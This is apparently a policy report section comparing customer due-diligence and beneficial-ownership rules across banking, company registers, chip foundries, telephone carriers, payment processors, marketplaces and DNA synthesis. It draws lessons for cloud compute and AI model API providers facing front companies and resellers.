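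The bank has to verify the identity of the people a company names as its owners, but not that they own it. It may take the customer's word on ownership unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on it. A front company can therefore pass by naming a friend of the hidden controller who has a valid passport. The 2024 proposal for cloud providers, which copies the 25% ownership threshold, would have much the same weakness.

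Until February 2026, banks had to collect the owners' details again whenever an established customer opened another account, as Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) explain. FinCEN ended this requirement because it considered the repeated checks a needless burden. DLA Piper's *FinCEN issues exceptive relief from beneficial ownership identification and verification requirements* (2026) notes that the change also covers mutual funds, brokers and dealers. According to Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026), a bank must now identify owners only in these cases:

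- A company opens its first account with the bank.
- Facts come up that reasonably call the earlier information into question.
- The bank's own risk procedures require a new check.

FinCEN expects the change to do little harm, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the US government. That is plausible for a family bakery that opens a savings account. But banks no longer have a set point at which they could discover that a company has changed hands. Somebody who buys a dormant company with an existing account might keep using the account until a payment looks odd.

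### Foreign banks and their customers

A foreign bank often keeps an account at a US bank, called a correspondent account, so that its customers can pay in dollars. Other foreign banks may send their own customers' payments through the same account, which is called nesting. The US bank sees one customer, much as a model provider sees one account when a reseller serves hundreds of users.

Regulations under section 312 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 require US banks to assess the money-laundering risk of every foreign bank that holds an account with them. If the foreign bank has one of certain high-risk licences, such as an offshore licence, the US bank must also find out whether other foreign banks use the account and take reasonable steps to learn enough about them to judge the risk. If the high-risk bank's shares are not publicly traded, the US bank must identify anyone who owns 10% or more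 of it.

Some foreign banks let their customers direct payments themselves through the foreign bank's correspondent account at a US bank. The US bank should then, where appropriate, find out who has that power and who owns the money. This is the closest banking arrangement to the resale of model access, where the reseller's customers write the requests. The US bank's inquiry also goes further than the cloud proposal, under which a supplier would review a foreign reseller's checks but not the reseller's customers.

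Banks found that they could avoid much of the work of identifying real owners by closing accounts. Morse (2019) reports that they ended thousands of correspondent relationships as financial rules tightened, because customers in developing countries brought in too little money to justify the cost. *Illicit Finance, De-risking and Private Infrastructures* argues that the closures changed the policy debate. Experts had long called the rules unfair or ineffective, but they did not seriously ask whether there was too much regulation until banks were cutting off whole markets.

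Cloud providers could respond in the same way if they were held responsible for their resellers' customers. A small reseller in Nairobi might lose its contract because it brought in less money than it cost to check, while a large reseller with many hidden users would still be worth keeping.

### Company registers in the United States, Britain and the EU

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 ordered a US register of company owners. Companies would report their owners to FinCEN, and banks could consult the reports with a customer's consent. Supporters said the information would help investigators uncover abuse of shell companies, according to Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*.

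On 21 March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners. A rule that took effect on 14 August 2026 made the exemption permanent, as Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues explain in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. FinCEN will also delete the information Americans had already filed, according to U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Foreign companies registered to do business in a US state must still report, but they can leave out American owners. New York has had its own disclosure law for foreign limited liability companies registered there since January 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke.

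A Delaware company wholly owned by a Chinese group does not have to report its owners to FinCEN. If it buys computing power, the provider has little with which to check the company's answers about who owns it.

Since 2016, Britain has required companies to name their "people with significant control" in a public register that anyone can search for free. These include anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or otherwise exercises significant influence. For nine years Companies House, the registrar, did not verify owners' identities. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) mentions an owner called Mr Jesus Christ, whose country of residence was "Heaven".

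Since 18 November 2025, directors and individual owners of UK companies have had to prove their identity. ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) reports the first year's results. Companies House had verified 12.18 million appointments, or 83% of those on the register. One person may hold several appointments, according to Biometric Update's *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year*. The checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. Companies House also says that better detection stopped over 2,700 suspicious companies from forming.

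The penalties have been light so far. Courts fined the first three directors convicted under the new rules between £80 and £307. A further 131 convictions, mainly for late annual filings, brought in £32,745, or about £250 each. Fines this small might persuade a forgetful director to comply, but they would not deter a hidden controller with a large budget.

The checks also do not yet cover some routes a hidden controller would use. Rules for companies that act as directors or owners will come later, according to Mondaq's *Understanding ECCTA*. People who file documents on a company's behalf will not need verification until November 2027 at the earliest, according to Mondaq's *Company Law*.

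In the EU, the main dispute has been over who may see the registers. A 2018 directive required governments to open them to the public. On 22 November 2022, in a case from Luxembourg, the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement because it interfered too heavily with owners' rights to privacy and data protection. Several countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, closed public access within days. Under a 2024 directive, governments had until July 2026 to give access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering.

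The directive also covers people who are likely to do business with a company and want to avoid a link to money laundering. A cloud provider might use this ground to look up a new customer. The ground would fit badly if the provider were worried only about export controls, because renting chips to a front for a Chinese group is not in itself money laundering.

From 10 July 2027, a single EU regulation will replace many national rules on customer checks. It sets the ownership threshold for identifying a real owner at 25% and treats control as a separate test. According to Jofre and Knobel's *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register* (2025), the EU can lower the threshold in high-risk sectors, for example to 15%. The regulation covers banks, lawyers, company formation agents and several other trades, but not cloud or model providers.

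### How accurate is the British register?

Because anyone can download the British register, researchers have been able to test it. Global Witness, a campaign group, analysed more than 10 million company records with volunteer data scientists in 2018. It found that 87% of companies named at least one owner. Most of the rest could have had a lawful reason not to, since a company with five equal shareholders has nobody above 25%. But some entries were hard to explain:

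- 10,150 companies named a foreign company as their owner, although it came from a country without an approved stock exchange and so was unlikely to qualify. Nearly three-quarters of these foreign companies had links to secrecy jurisdictions.
- 328 companies belonged to circles in which each company supposedly controlled the next and the last controlled the first.
- At one business centre in Leeds, 95% of the 1,157 companies registered there declared that they had no owner to report.

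In the most serious example, three British companies allegedly received about $1.7 billion from PrivatBank, a Ukrainian lender, through fraudulent loans. All three told the register in 2017 that they had reasonable cause to believe they had no controlling owner, and two later named a man from the Ukrainian city where the bank has its headquarters. Reuters found no sign of the companies at their London addresses.

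Jofre and Knobel repeated the exercise with data from June 2024, before identity checks began. Of 6.1 million companies and similar bodies, 20% listed no individual owner. Most of these had no ownership record at all, which could reflect a lawful exemption, a mistake or a breach of the rules. One person appeared as the owner of 1,296 companies and was linked to a formation agent that sells shelf companies.

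In another entry, 41 people each claimed between 25% and 50% of the votes in the same company, which adds up to more than 1,000%. This was probably an innocent mistake, since the company's name suggests that residents formed it to manage their building. A program could easily reject such an entry. The owner of 1,296 companies is harder to deal with, because a nominee is a real person who can pass an identity check as often as required.

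The register can also be correct but unhelpful. If the Singapore company in the earlier example were British, its entry could truthfully name only the founder, because a widely held Chinese group would have to appear only if it was listed on an approved stock exchange.

In *For Whose Benefit*, Keatinge and Moiseianko (2024) recommend the widest possible access to ownership data where nobody independently checks what companies file. The British figures support this, since outsiders found most of the problems described here. When the government made company data free in 2015, searches rose from about 6 million a year to more than 2 billion. By contrast, a closed arrangement for sharing ownership data with Britain's overseas territories handled just over 70 requests in about two years.

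### Did disclosure change behaviour?

The best evidence that registers deter people comes from Scottish limited partnerships, a type of business that had become notorious in money-laundering scandals. These partnerships have had to name their owners since June 2017. In the last quarter of that year, people formed 80% fewer of them than at the peak in late 2015, according to Global Witness.

The register cannot have caused all of this fall, because the peak came a year and a half before the rule, and the scandals were putting off honest users too. The people who left may also have moved to another type of company or another country. If a front moved from one cloud provider to a rival in the same way, the first provider would be rid of it, but the party behind the front would still get the chips.

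### Testing the people who sell companies

Registers and banks both depend on information supplied when a company is formed. The agent who sells the company is often best placed to check it. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents do so. In 2010–11 they posed as 21 invented consultants and sent about 7,400 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries, saying they wanted a company and asking which identity documents they would need.

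All the consultants gave ordinary reasons, such as limiting their liability or keeping their affairs confidential. The researchers varied the rest of the message at random. Some customers came from countries with little corruption, while others came from countries with a lot of it and worked in government procurement, or had profiles that suggested links to terrorism. Because the researchers assigned the emails to agents at random, any differences in the replies beyond random variation must come from the message.

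Of the agents' replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. The researchers calculated how many agents a customer would have to approach, on average, before one offered a company without asking for any documents:

| Where the agent was | Approaches needed |
|---|---|
| Tax havens | 25.2 |
| Developing countries | 12 |
| Rich countries | 7.8 |
| United States (separate sample) | 10.9 |

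The American figure would be lower if fewer US agents had ignored the emails. Of those that replied, 41.5% asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample, and only 10 of the 1,722 agents in the US sample asked for certified documents. Agents in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada, the states that sell the most companies to foreigners, were among the worst. The researchers found no agent in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas who would skip identification.

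The researchers have a good explanation for the surprising result in tax havens. Several of the places with near-perfect records license and inspect their agents, partly because richer countries had pressed tax havens to clean up. The United States does not regulate its agents this way.

Signs of risk made less difference than they should have. In the international sample, agents responded to the main types of email as follows (the remainder asked for uncertified documents):

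| Type of email | Offered a company with no ID | Asked for certified ID | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 8.7% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Extra money for confidentiality | 6.0% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |

Agents were more likely to ignore the apparently corrupt customers, but those who replied were no stricter with them. Agents were clearly more careful about terrorism. When the customer offered extra money, fewer agents asked for certified documents, and the researchers conclude that some agents will break the rules for a fee. The evidence is mixed, since fewer agents also offered a company without requiring any documents.

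Silence could be a polite refusal, which would make the agents look better. The researchers tested this by sending a harmless question to agents who had not replied, and about nine in ten ignored that too. The experiment also measured only offers, so an agent who wrote that no documents were necessary might still have asked for a passport before completing the sale.

The team repeated the experiment in 2020–21 with about 5,400 emails. After a decade of new laws on ownership, 10% of the emails produced an offer that required no identification, compared with 8.7% the first time. This shows no sign of improvement, but the difference is too small to prove that compliance got worse, and the pool of agents had changed. Findley and colleagues also compared agents' behaviour in the first round with a score for each country's laws. Agents in countries with stricter laws complied more often, but the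 score explained only about 17% of the variation.

### Testing banks

A company is of limited use to a money launderer without a bank account, so Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real companies and asked about 5,000 banks to open accounts for them. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021) describes the experiment, and *Banking bad?* (2024) is the final published version. ICIJ, the journalists' consortium behind the Panama Papers, reports in *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) that the researchers formed the companies in places ranging from Australia and New Zealand, as low-risk comparisons, to the Seychelles, Papua New Guinea and Pakistan.

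The banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 emails, or 22.7%. Those that answered hardly distinguished between customers. They refused more often when a company had links to Pakistan or its owner demanded secrecy, but they did not ask the other risky customers for more proof, and were even less likely to ask companies from offshore centres for the owner's identity documents. They also treated a company with a turnover of $30 million much the same as one with $500,000.

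About a third of the banks that asked for identity documents did not specify that they wanted the owner's. The representative who wrote the email could have sent their own passport, and the bank would then have held a genuine, correctly verified document for the wrong person.

Under international rules, banks should look harder at riskier customers, and 116 scholars whom Findley and colleagues surveyed before their experiment expected them to do so. The researchers think banks follow fixed routines because a large organisation finds it easier to train staff in one procedure than to trust their judgement. The results fit this explanation, but the banks' replies came from the first stage of an application. A bank may send everyone the same list of documents and look more closely later, which the experiment was not designed to measure.

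Other evidence suggests that later checks are often poor too. In 2011 Britain's financial regulator found that more than half of the banks it surveyed had failed to carry out the extra checks required for high-risk customers. Some explained this by saying that the customers were "very nice" or came from a respectable family.

### How much criminal money do the controls stop?

Nobody can directly measure the share of criminal money that authorities catch, because nobody knows how much criminals make. Global Witness cites estimates that authorities around the world detect as little as 1% of criminal proceeds and seize about 0.2%. The true rates could be several times higher and still be very low.

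Senior FATF officials have been almost as critical as the academics. In remarks that Findley and colleagues quote, its president, Marcus Pleyer, complained in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers take "a basic tick-box approach". Its executive secretary, David Lewis, said in 2019 that the measures expected of banks had a "100% failure rate".

Defenders of these rules can fairly object that seizures are the wrong thing to count. Seizure statistics miss criminals who give up on opening a bank account, or who have to pay a nominee and wait months for one. Bank records also help convict people whose money nobody recovers. Findley and colleagues accept that the FATF has achieved a lot on paper, since nearly every country now has laws and agencies to find dirty money.

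In 2020–21 a customer needed only about ten emails to find an untraceable company, which weakens the deterrence argument. The system mostly burdens people who have done nothing wrong, including bank customers in poor countries who lost access to dollar payments. FinCEN's decision to drop repeated checks suggests that the US Treasury also thinks some of the work was not worth the burden.

### What carries over to computing

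Cloud and model providers should require evidence for what a customer says about its owners. Banks have legal powers, trained staff and decades of practice, yet many still accept whoever the customer names. Providers could easily make the same mistake, because the person who opens an account is often an employee or a contractor. To learn who is in control, a provider has to ask for documents about the controller rather than the applicant.

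People who know the threshold can also stay below it. If a hidden controller gives 20% of a company to each of five relatives, a bank will correctly find no owner above 25% and record only a manager. The Open Government Partnership's *What Does the UK Beneficial Ownership Data Show Us?* warned early on that people could use the British threshold to stay hidden. It is hard to know how many have done so, because the register does not show a 24% stake.

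Lowering the threshold is the obvious remedy. Jofre and Knobel set out the Tax Justice Network's argument that this would cost little, because a company already has to trace all of its shares to be sure that nobody holds more than 25%. One person may hold several small stakes through different routes. Critics reply that banks and registers would have more people to verify, and the campaign group Open Ownership accepts that very low thresholds can add cost without much useful information. Countries can compromise by lowering the threshold only where the risk is high. Armenia, for instance, uses 10% for mining companies, according to Open Ownership's *Beneficial ownership in law*.

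A similar rule for customers who rent thousands of AI chips would affect few businesses. It would catch the five relatives, but not a Chinese client that holds no shares and directs the company by contract. A lower threshold is therefore probably less useful in computing than in banking, where a company's owner usually wants its money.

Resellers, like company formation agents, deal directly with the real customer. Agents in Jersey and Wyoming sold the same kind of product but behaved very differently, so a cloud provider has no reason to assume that a reseller follows its written policy. The provider could check this inexpensively with the researchers' method, by posing as a suspicious customer, asking its own resellers for access and seeing which of them ask who is really buying.

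## How do other industries deal with customers who front for someone else?

Banks mostly ask who owns a customer. In other industries, the owner often matters less than whoever will use the product or collect the proceeds, so suppliers have had to look for that party in other ways. Chip foundries now face the strictest rules. Telephone carriers, payment processors, online marketplaces and makers of synthetic DNA also check customers, with mixed results.

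### Chip foundries

Foundries make chips that other companies design, and they may never learn which products the chips end up in. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose factories in Taiwan fall under US export rules because they use American technology. Those rules forbid TSMC to make chips for the Chinese technology group Huawei.

In autumn 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a chip made by TSMC. It matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2025). Lennart Heim, then at the research institute RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips of this design and that they had probably gone to Huawei. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and in January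 2025 the US Commerce Department put Sophgo on the Entity List.

In a letter to BIS, John Moolenaar (2026), the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, called Sophgo a Huawei front company. Citing SemiAnalysis, he valued the wafers that TSMC made for Sophgo at about $500 million. Export rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the sales, and Reuters' sources said TSMC's could be $1 billion or more. In August 2026, Moolenaar still described the penalty as potential. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and is cooperating with the investigation. In the closest precedent, the disk drive maker Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million over $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei.

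TSMC needed to know how powerful Sophgo's chip was and who would receive it. A better ownership check would not have helped much, since Sophgo was openly Chinese. Heim argued that TSMC should not have made this design for any company headquartered in China, because the design was plainly meant for AI. If he is right, TSMC could have refused the order without suspecting Huawei.

Foundries struggle to judge a chip's power because the customer supplies the specifications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) explained that a customer could order pieces that each looked harmless and have another company package them into a restricted product. Some contracts stopped the foundry from analysing the design file. BIS had earlier told foundries to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a red flag, but it found that smaller chips could also exceed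 the performance limit.

In January 2025, BIS therefore reversed the starting point with what people in the industry call the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. As ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains, BIS presumes that a logic chip is a restricted data centre chip if a foundry makes it with "16/14 nanometer" technology or anything more advanced. Foundries have had that technology for about a decade, so the presumption covers a great many ordinary chips. A foundry could overcome it in three ways:

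- The chip's designer has "approved" or "authorized" status.
- A foundry packages the chip outside the restricted countries and verifies the number of transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved verifies the number of transistors.

WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes the last two routes, which let the foundry rely on something it or a trusted company can count. The designer's status, by contrast, depends on government agencies, which approve designers after considering their export record, their history of buying advanced chips and any doubts about their ownership. The first list had 33 names, including Apple, Nvidia and Boeing. A new front company would struggle to get on the list, as it would to join Anthropic's Glasswing programme.

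Authorized designers have not been through that process. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, and no ultimate parent in a restricted country. The foundry fills in a vetting form on each designer and reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) every quarter. The form covers whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether it is on a government list, and whether anybody in the deal seems to be overpaying or has named a freight forwarder as the final destination. An unresolved "yes" to one of these warning signs is a red flag. BIS meant authorized status to be temporary, and its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cut-off from April to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer will have to apply for approval and can remain authorized for only 180 days.

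For about 18 months it was unclear whether the rule had any force. The worldwide licence requirement behind it came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department stopped enforcing in May 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to BIS in July 2026 that this had removed the requirement that made the foundry rule effective. Moolenaar thought the rule had become ambiguous but had not been repealed, and wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following it. The head of BIS had testified that supplying a Chinese front company would still be a violation. That did not address Warren's concern, because the licence requirement was meant to catch fronts that nobody had recognised.

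The November 2026 rule made clear that a foundry now needs a licence to ship a restricted chip to any country if the designer is neither approved nor authorized, according to The National Law Review. BIS also withdrew the two transistor-counting routes for designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, many other countries under tighter controls, or Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Singapore is also not on the list for authorized status, so even a Singapore designer with no Chinese owner needs BIS's approval, or its foundry needs a licence. Holland & Knight notes that designers in Israel cannot become authorized either.

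According to Morales (2026), TSMC has reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers because of the rule, and the new controls threaten the supply of chips for phones, televisions and cars. These designers were openly Chinese, so the pause shows that foundries take the presumption seriously, but not that it exposes fronts.

### Telephone carriers

Fraudsters who make illegal automated calls often rent lines from small internet telephone companies under false names. Each call may pass through several carriers before it reaches the victim, and the last carrier knows only which company handed it the call.

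Since 2021, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, has required carriers to take "affirmative, effective measures" to stop new and renewing customers from originating illegal calls, including knowing who those customers are. A carrier must also take reasonable steps to ensure that any company handing it calls directly is not using it for large volumes of illegal traffic. This duty covers only the carrier's immediate supplier of calls. To trace a call further back, an industry group asks each carrier in turn where the call came from, and the carrier must answer within 24 hours.

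Carriers must also refuse calls that come directly from companies not listed in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, where companies describe how they prevent illegal calls. Removal from the database threatens a small carrier's whole business, and the FCC removed 1,203 companies in August 2025, according to the National Law Review.

The FCC first tried to punish a company for failing to know its customers in February 2025, when it proposed a fine of nearly $4.5 million against Telnyx, an internet telephone company. Customers had given Telnyx false names and addresses and, on their first day of service, made about 1,800 calls posing as the FCC's "Fraud Prevention Team", which does not exist. Some reached FCC staff. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Telnyx LLC for Alleged Robocall Violations* (2025), Telnyx had collected names,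 postal and email addresses and IP addresses but had done nothing to corroborate them. The FCC also noted that Telnyx had accepted Bitcoin, but did not base the charge on this.

Broadband Breakfast's *Telnyx Calls FCC's $4.5 Million Penalty 'Mistaken'* (2025) reports that Telnyx denied the allegations and said it had exceeded the FCC's expectations. The company has a fair complaint. It shut the accounts down quickly and, according to Devine, Bagg and Smith, lawyers who advise telecoms companies, it reported the fraud itself. They also note that the FCC had not previously set out the checks it expected. Mondaq's *Vague Rules Strictly Enforced* (2025) calculates that the proposed fine comes to $2,500 a call, for what was arguably one mistake. A fine set this way grows with the number of calls a customer makes, even if the carrier made only one mistake.

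The FCC voted 3 to 1 to propose the penalty. The dissenting commissioner, Nathan Simington, cited a recent Supreme Court decision that limits agencies' power to impose penalties without a jury, according to *FCC Proposes First of its Kind $4.5 Million Penalty on Voice Provider* (2025). The notice is only a proposal, and Telnyx has stressed that the FCC has not determined that the company did anything wrong.

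There is better evidence for the effect of orders to cut off specific callers. In July 2022, the FCC ordered all American carriers to stop carrying calls from a network of companies that sold car warranties, the best known of which was Sumco Panama. A year later, it fined the network almost $300 million for more than five billion illegal calls and reported that calls of this type had fallen by 99%. The FCC had identified the people behind the network, and every carrier had to refuse them at the same time. A single carrier's identity checks could not have achieved this, because the callers would have switched to another carrier.

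### Payment processors

A payment processor connects merchants to the banks that handle card payments. Banks drop merchants whose customers dispute too many charges and report them to a shared list, so dishonest merchants come back under the names of shell companies. Splitting sales among several shell companies also makes the disputes harder to notice. Mastercard, for example, flags a merchant that has at least 100 disputes in a month if they exceed 1.5% of its transactions. A merchant with 300 disputes a month could stay below the first threshold by spreading them evenly across ten shell companies, each with 30.

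I Works, a scheme that charged people for online memberships they had not agreed to buy, used this method. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged in 2014 that the processor CardFlex had helped I Works open nearly 300 accounts in the names of about 30 shell companies. The scheme took more than $26 million from consumers through these accounts.

No single American statute specifies how thoroughly payment processors must check who is behind a merchant. Card networks and banks set the detailed checks by contract, and the FTC prosecutes the worst failures afterwards. The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule forbids anyone to give substantial assistance to a telemarketer when they know, or "consciously avoid knowing", that it is deceiving people. This standard is close to the wilful blindness that courts treat as knowledge in other cases. The FTC usually proves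 conscious avoidance with warnings the processor received, such as high dispute rates, several merchants sharing an address, or complaints from a bank.

The FTC can also call a practice unfair without proving that the company knew of any wrongdoing. *FTC v. Neovi* (2010) concerned Qchex, a website that created and sent cheques for its users without verifying that they had authority over the bank accounts. Qchex had frozen more than 13,000 accounts for fraud, and users had drawn over $400 million in cheques through those accounts. A federal appeals court held the company liable even though its customers had told the lies. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2021, however, the FTC has found it much harder to recover consumers' losses unless the company also broke a specific rule or statute, which makes the telemarketing standard more important.

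The penalty under that standard can far exceed what the processor earned. In 2017, another appeals court upheld an order making Universal Processing Services jointly liable for the full $1.7 million that a telemarketing scheme had taken.

In June 2025, the British company Paddle and its American subsidiary agreed to pay $5 million to settle an FTC case. Paddle was a "merchant of record", meaning it sold other companies' software to the public in its own name, so the banks saw Paddle's account rather than the sellers behind it. According to the FTC, this gave foreign operators of deceptive tech-support schemes access to the American card system. Two of the sellers, Restoro and Reimage, had paid $26 million in 2024 to settle claims that they used fake virus warnings to frighten people into buying repairs. Paddle also accepted a ban on processing payments for tech-support telemarketers and agreed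 to screen and monitor its clients.

Paddle settled, so no court tested the allegations. Its case differs from CardFlex's because an honest business already fronted for the sellers, so they did not need to invent shell companies. The settlements show that the FTC will make an intermediary pay, but they don't show the number of fronts that processors now turn away.

### Online marketplaces

People who sell counterfeit or stolen goods online lose their accounts and open new ones under other names. The US INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, requires marketplaces to identify "high-volume" sellers, those with at least 200 sales of new goods and $5,000 in revenue within a year. The marketplace must collect a bank account, a tax number and contact details, verify them within ten days and ask the seller every year whether any of these details have changed. Once a seller reaches $20,000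 in annual revenue, the marketplace must disclose the seller's name and address to buyers.

The marketplace does not have to find a company's owners. For a seller that is a business, it may accept the ID of "an individual acting on behalf of" the seller, or a government document with the business's name and address. A front company can easily meet either requirement. The Act does require a large seller to disclose if somebody else will supply the product. Sellers can also avoid the checks by splitting their sales across accounts. Someone who makes 1,500 sales through ten accounts, with 150 on each, would not be checked on any of them.

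Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to most platforms since February 2024, covers businesses regardless of how many sales they make. Before letting a business sell to consumers, a platform must obtain its contact details, a copy of an ID document or electronic identification, payment account details and any company registration number. This list also leaves out the business's owners. The platform must then make "best efforts" to assess whether the information is reliable, using free official databases or supporting documents. According to the Act's preamble, platforms need not carry out excessive or costly investigations. Small platforms are exempt.

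In the United States, the FTC and state attorneys general can seek about $53,000 for each violation. EU fines can reach 6% of a platform's worldwide turnover. The early cases have been mild by comparison. In September 2025, Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace, agreed to pay $2 million in the first case under the INFORM Act. The case was mainly about what Temu showed shoppers, such as sellers' details and ways to report suspicious activity. In June 2025, the European Commission accepted binding commitments from AliExpress, Alibaba's marketplace, that included tracing its sellers.

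Amazon has published the most useful figures on whether checks deter bad sellers. It counted 6 million attempts by bad actors to open selling accounts in 2020 and 700,000 in 2023. The INFORM Act can't have caused most of the fall, which came before the law took effect. Amazon credits its own verification, which includes checking documents and speaking to applicants by video. But the company chose what to count as an attempt, and some rejected sellers may have moved to other sites.

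### Makers of synthetic DNA

DNA synthesis companies make genetic sequences to order for research laboratories. A malicious buyer could pose as a laboratory or order through one. In 2006, a Guardian reporter had a short piece of smallpox DNA, harmless by itself, delivered to a house in north London. The reporter used an invented company name, a mobile phone number and a free email address.

Careful suppliers of synthetic DNA compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and, if it matches, check that the buyer has a legitimate reason to want it. Under guidance that the US health department issued in 2023, suppliers should establish that both the customer who places an order and the end user who will work with the DNA are legitimate. This is the most explicit request among the five industries to look past the account holder.

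Gene synthesis also has the weakest legal requirements of these industries. US screening guidance is voluntary. A separate 2024 White House framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. American suppliers therefore entered 2026 with no general legal duty to screen orders or customers, though export controls cover some sequences sent abroad and suppliers still may not sell to people under sanctions. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening mandatory. The UK also relies on guidance. The European Commission proposed binding checks in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act.

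Because there is no general duty, there has been no leading enforcement case, and tests provide the best evidence. In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, 36 of which shipped them. Many suppliers belong to an industry consortium whose members promise to screen, so the result suggests that this promise does not guarantee effective screening.

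### The five industries compared

| Industry | How far the supplier must look | Penalty | Leading case | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundries | The designer, its ultimate parent and other parties to the order | Up to twice the value of the sales | TSMC and Sophgo, possibly $1 billion or more | TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers |
| Telephone carriers | The customer, and the carrier directly upstream | A fine for each illegal call, or loss of access to the network | Telnyx, nearly $4.5 million proposed | Car warranty calls fell 99% after a cut-off order |
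| Payment processors | No fixed depth, but they may not avoid the truth | Repaying victims' losses, and bans | Paddle, $5 million | Little public data |
| Marketplaces | The seller or its representative | About $53,000 a violation in the US, up to 6% of turnover in the EU | Temu, $2 million | Amazon's figures fell mostly before the US law |
| DNA makers | The customer and the end user, under voluntary guidance | None under the guidance | None | 36 of 38 suppliers shipped test orders |

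Marketplaces have the clearest list of documents to collect and DNA makers have the best description of whom to look for, but there has been little enforcement against fronts in either industry. Foundries and carriers have stronger rules because a government can stop the business by refusing a licence or removing a carrier from the database.

### Renting out large clusters

A company that rents out thousands of AI chips most resembles a chip foundry. Both have a fairly small number of large customers, negotiate with them before supplying anything, and may serve a company working for someone else, as Sophgo allegedly was. A list of vetted customers could work for either.

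The main difference is what the supplier can measure. BIS built the foundry rule on the manufacturing process and the number of transistors because a foundry or a packaging company can check both without trusting the customer. A data centre has no similar way to check whom a model serves. BIS defined the November 2026 limit partly by the client behind the customer, so the operator again has to ask the customer.

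Chips can also be traced to their manufacturer. TechInsights found TSMC's silicon by opening a Huawei processor that anyone could examine. If a Dutch company trained a model on rented chips and sent it to a Chinese client, nobody could tell from the model which data centre had been used. An investigator would need the operator's records or a witness.

A customer that a cloud provider rejects can also find another supplier more easily than a rejected chip designer can. BIS notes that only a small number of foundries can make the restricted chips, so a designer rejected by TSMC has few alternatives. Data centres with several hundred H100s are far more common, and moving a training project takes much less work than adapting a chip design to another foundry. A designer, who may spend more than a year on a chip, can also start the vetting early, but a customer that wants 1,000 chips for six weeks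 can't wait several months for government agencies to meet.

### Selling API access

Telephone carriers are the closest match for model providers. Both open accounts quickly, handle huge numbers of small transactions and receive much of their traffic through other businesses. A carrier is directly responsible only for the company that hands it the calls, and a model provider usually knows only the reseller. Someone opening a false account with a model provider could give a genuine-looking name and address, as the Telnyx customers did.

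The comparison with phone carriers is limited because illegal calls are easier to detect and trace than distillation campaigns. Every illegal call reaches somebody who can report it, and Telnyx's callers even rang the regulator, whereas only the provider receives the questions in a distillation campaign. Telnyx's customers also made about 1,800 calls on their first day, while the accounts in the alleged Alibaba campaign averaged about 26 exchanges a day each, which makes them harder to notice. American carriers can trace a call back through one another because the FCC requires them to answer, but Anthropic can't compel a reseller in Beijing to do the same.

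Payment processing is a better model for aggregators of AI models. Like Paddle, an aggregator has a genuine account that covers customers the supplier cannot see, and the model provider is in the position of the bank. But the FTC pursued Paddle because American consumers had lost money, whereas if a foreign laboratory copies a model through an aggregator, the provider bears the loss and can already protect itself by closing the account. Payment processors also get a useful warning from disputed charges, but a laboratory satisfied with the model's answers will not dispute its charges.

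For models that could help with cyberattacks, DNA synthesis is the closer comparison, since the supplier can examine both the request and the person making it. A DNA maker knows to ask more questions when an order matches a known pathogen, and a model provider can do the same when a customer asks for help exploiting a software flaw. Distillation has no equivalent of the pathogen database, because it works with harmless questions. Unlike a model provider, a DNA maker also needs a physical address to ship the order to.

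## How reliably can a provider detect a hidden controller?

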